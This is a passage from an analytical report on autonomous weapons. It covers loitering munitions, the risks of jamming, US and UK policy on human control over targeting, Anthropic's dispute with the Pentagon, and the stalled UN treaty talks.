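Jamming can also undermine the limits set before launch. A weapon can stay inside its permitted area only if it can determine its position, and jammers can block or falsify satellite navigation signals. In May 2026 a Ukrainian drone hit an oil facility in Latvia by mistake. TecnoAndroid gives Russian interference with the drone's autonomous systems as one possible explanation. If so, a geographical limit would have failed in the same conditions that make armed forces want autonomy.

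War on the Rocks' *The United Kingdom’s Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (2026) says that a fully autonomous Russian drone killed three Ukrainian civilians in July 2026, reportedly the first documented case in Ukraine of a weapon killing civilians with no human involvement. A single case can't show whether software makes more mistakes than pilots do. The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities* gives an estimate that drones cause about 70% of Russian casualties, but this can't show it either, because it doesn't separate drones that chose their own targets from those that pilots steered.

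The number of weapons that have chosen their own targets may still be small. In November 2026, campaigners against these weapons said that armed forces had used drones able to strike independently, but only in select instances, according to *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, an Associated Press report carried by WFTV.

### Weapons that search for targets

People may decide less beforehand when a loitering weapon searches an area than in either of the other uses. They choose where it searches, for how long and for what, but may not know whether the area contains a target.

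The idea is older than modern AI. In the 1980s the US Navy built a version of the Tomahawk missile that flew towards an enemy ship beyond the horizon, then turned on its radar to search for the ship, which might have moved since launch. Paul Scharre, an expert on autonomous weapons cited by Deveraux, calls it the first fully autonomous weapon to enter service. The navy never fired it at an enemy.

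Scharre thinks cost is one reason such weapons didn't spread. Commanders hesitated to fire an expensive missile unless they clearly knew where the target was, because they might waste it. So even commanders who didn't care about civilians had a reason to seek evidence first. Cheap drones remove that reason. Deveraux welcomes the change because an army could send out hundreds at a time. Written rules would then have to provide the restraint that high prices used to provide.

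The US Air Force and Army also developed a small flying munition that could search a wide area for several kinds of vehicle. It passed its tests, but the Pentagon never fielded it. According to Robert Work, a former deputy defence secretary whom Deveraux quotes, this was because leaders worried about attacks on the wrong targets, especially as the search area grew or the mission lasted longer. In the valley calculation, more time and a larger area likewise increase the chance that a civilian will arrive.

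Limiting a weapon to a narrow type of target can partly offset the risk of letting it search for a long time. During the Cold War, the United States developed the CAPTOR mine, which sat on the seabed, listened for submarines and launched a torpedo at them while ignoring surface ships. It could wait far longer than a drone can fly, but civilians rarely travel by submarine. A weapon that searches for active air-defence radars has a similar advantage, but one that searches for pickup trucks carrying armed men does not, because farmers and aid workers also drive pickups.

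The best combat figures in Deveraux's monograph are for a weapon that did little searching. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American artillery fired shells that each released two small munitions, which scanned a circle about 150 metres wide for armoured vehicles as they fell. They destroyed nearly 50 vehicles. Deveraux doesn't say how many shells the artillery fired or whether any hit the wrong target, so the figure doesn't give an error rate. The good results are also weak evidence about a drone that patrols a supply route for hours, because the gunners had chosen a small patch of ground and the situation there had little time to change while the munitions fell.

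A loitering weapon could in principle wait before striking, as Arkin hoped, because it has no crew at risk. It could circle until a doubtful object moved or turned, and fly home if the doubt remained. But somebody has to program it to do this, and a commander who has bought hundreds of cheap drones may prefer that each one hit something. It may also be hard to find out what they hit. Deveraux notes that nobody might even know a strike had taken place, so investigators could miss the worst mistakes.

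### American rules and the pressure to change them

The Pentagon issued its main policy on these weapons, Directive 3000.09, in 2012 and last revised it in 2023. The directive requires that the people using a weapon can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" to decisions about force, but it does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each attack. Senior officials must approve a new weapon's development, and the weapon must pass realistic tests against an enemy that tries to interfere with it.

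The directive also requires an autonomous weapon to complete its attacks within a time and area that match the commander's intentions. As Deveraux reads it, a weapon that can't do so must request new instructions from an operator, and if it can't reach one, it must return to base or destroy itself. A jammed weapon may therefore finish the mission people gave it but may not widen it. Deveraux complains that the directive uses "appropriate" nearly two dozen times without telling commanders what they must do. Even the basic terms are in dispute. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating the definitions rather than replacing them.

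American policy is moving towards more autonomy. In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine. According to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report published by NDTV, the new text describes a future shift from systems in which a human starts an action to systems in which AI starts it "with human monitoring". This would move the human from in the loop to on the loop. The document adds that the speed of future warfare and rivals' progress in AI may require completely autonomous systems, though it acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas.

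The Pentagon replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. This description of the present and the doctrine's description of a possible future could both be accurate.

In June 2026 a presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomous weapons, according to *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, a Spanish version of a Bloomberg report carried by Formosa Deportiva. It isn't clear whether the Pentagon met that deadline. On 30 September Defense Secretary Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer. C4ISRNET's *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026) says the command is meant to fix a purchasing system that can't keep up with technology.

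The need for speed is a strong argument for letting AI fire without approval in missile defence, where waiting could mean losing a ship. The argument is much weaker for a fixed target such as the school in Minab, where another day's delay would have given planners time to look at a recent image. A rule that allowed AI to start attacks whenever warfare is fast would apply to both cases.

Companies that supply the software can also set limits. Anthropic, whose Claude models the US military has used within Maven, refused to let the Pentagon use them in fully autonomous weapons, arguing that today's models aren't reliable enough. The Pentagon wanted to use them for any lawful purpose and objected to a supplier limiting military operations. It blacklisted the company, and a US appeals court has upheld the blacklisting, C4ISRNET reported by 1 October 2026.

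Anthropic and the Pentagon are largely answering different questions. Anthropic's reason is about how well the software works, so it would weaken if tests showed that the models had become reliable. The Pentagon's reason would apply even if the software were unreliable, because it is about who should set the rules. A government could accept that elected leaders should decide and still conclude that the software isn't ready.

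### The British debate

Since 2022 British policy has required "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. In 2023 the defence minister James Cartlidge told Parliament that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any, according to Anews' *UK minister* (2023). The requirement leaves open whether the involvement must come before launch or at the moment of attack, so Wood and Deveraux could both accept it, as could someone who wanted a person to approve every shot.

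In February 2026 Britain's Ministry of Defence began to review its rules on autonomous systems, which it said were out of date. By June officials were considering whether to drop the requirement that humans always choose targets. Al Carns, the armed forces minister, said it might be necessary to remove the human in exceptional circumstances, because Britain's enemies "won't care about having a human in the loop". The Russian state outlet Sputnik Türkiye quoted his interview with the Financial Times in *İngiliz ordusu ölümcül saldırılara, ‘insan onayı’ olmadan izin vermeyi değerlendiriyor* (2026). It reported that Carns also said there should always be a human in the loop, and that some British missiles already identify and hit targets themselves.

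An enemy's lack of scruples is a reason for Britain to have the same weapons only if requiring human approval would make British forces lose, as it might when missiles are arriving or the communications link has failed. Carns seems to have had such cases in mind, since he wanted the ability to remove the human when necessary. It is difficult to define "necessary" narrowly enough that commanders can't apply it to an ordinary bombing campaign.

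The legal scholar Jessica Dorsey, quoted in TecnoAndroid, says the change could put significant pressure on the law governing accountability, predictability and the protection of civilians. Computer Weekly's *UK MoD awards more than two dozen contracts for AI targeting systems* (2026) reports that critics expect faster targeting to kill more civilians. Overton (2026), in *Autonomous military targeting*, says the ministry fails to record civilian harm. If he is right, Britain would struggle to tell whether dropping human target selection had increased that harm.

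By the end of the year the government was still promising human involvement. UA.News' *UK backs UN work on autonomous weapons document* summarises a parliamentary answer in which the defence minister, Luke Pollard, said autonomous weapons could reduce the danger to troops and operate where an enemy tries to deny access. He added that people must remain responsible for decisions to use force and be involved in the use of weapons that select and attack targets.

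### The Red Cross and the UN talks

The ICRC wants a binding treaty that bans autonomous weapons whose effects people can't predict and those that target human beings, and restricts the rest. It argues that someone who launches an autonomous weapon may be unable to predict what it will hit, unlike someone who fires a rifle and can predict the bullet's path.

Under the ICRC's proposal, a ship could probably keep its automatic defence against missiles, subject to limits. A drone that took over from its pilot and picked out a soldier would be illegal, even at a front line with no civilians. A loitering weapon that hunted radars might be legal within a small area for a short time. The proposal's ban on autonomous weapons that target people would also remove the hardest cases of surrender, though a weapon aimed at a tank could still kill its crew.

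A Geneva conference on the UN convention on conventional weapons ended on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that governments gave a group of experts two years to develop an "instrument" and recommend whether it should be binding. The UN secretary-general had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026. In October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee had backed a resolution calling for negotiations.

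Nearly 100 states wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The News' *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). The convention has 128 member states and works by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. Supporters of a treaty fear that these weapons will become too common to regulate. WFTV says that the leading developers, including Russia and the United States, want fewer restrictions on developing them.

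The opponents have also made legal arguments. Russia said in 2024 that "meaningful human control" has no general relation to law and only politicises the discussion. In a 2018 working paper, the United States compared an autonomous weapon confined to an enemy headquarters complex with artillery fired at the same ground, which the law already permits. The comparison works for a small military site and a short attack, but it weakens as the area and duration grow, because gunners don't shell a whole valley for two hours in case a tank enters it.

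Some observers and former officers now say states should be ready to negotiate outside the convention, according to InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026). Negotiating there would prevent a single government from blocking the text. However, a treaty binds only the states that join it, and the United States, Russia and Israel could stay out.
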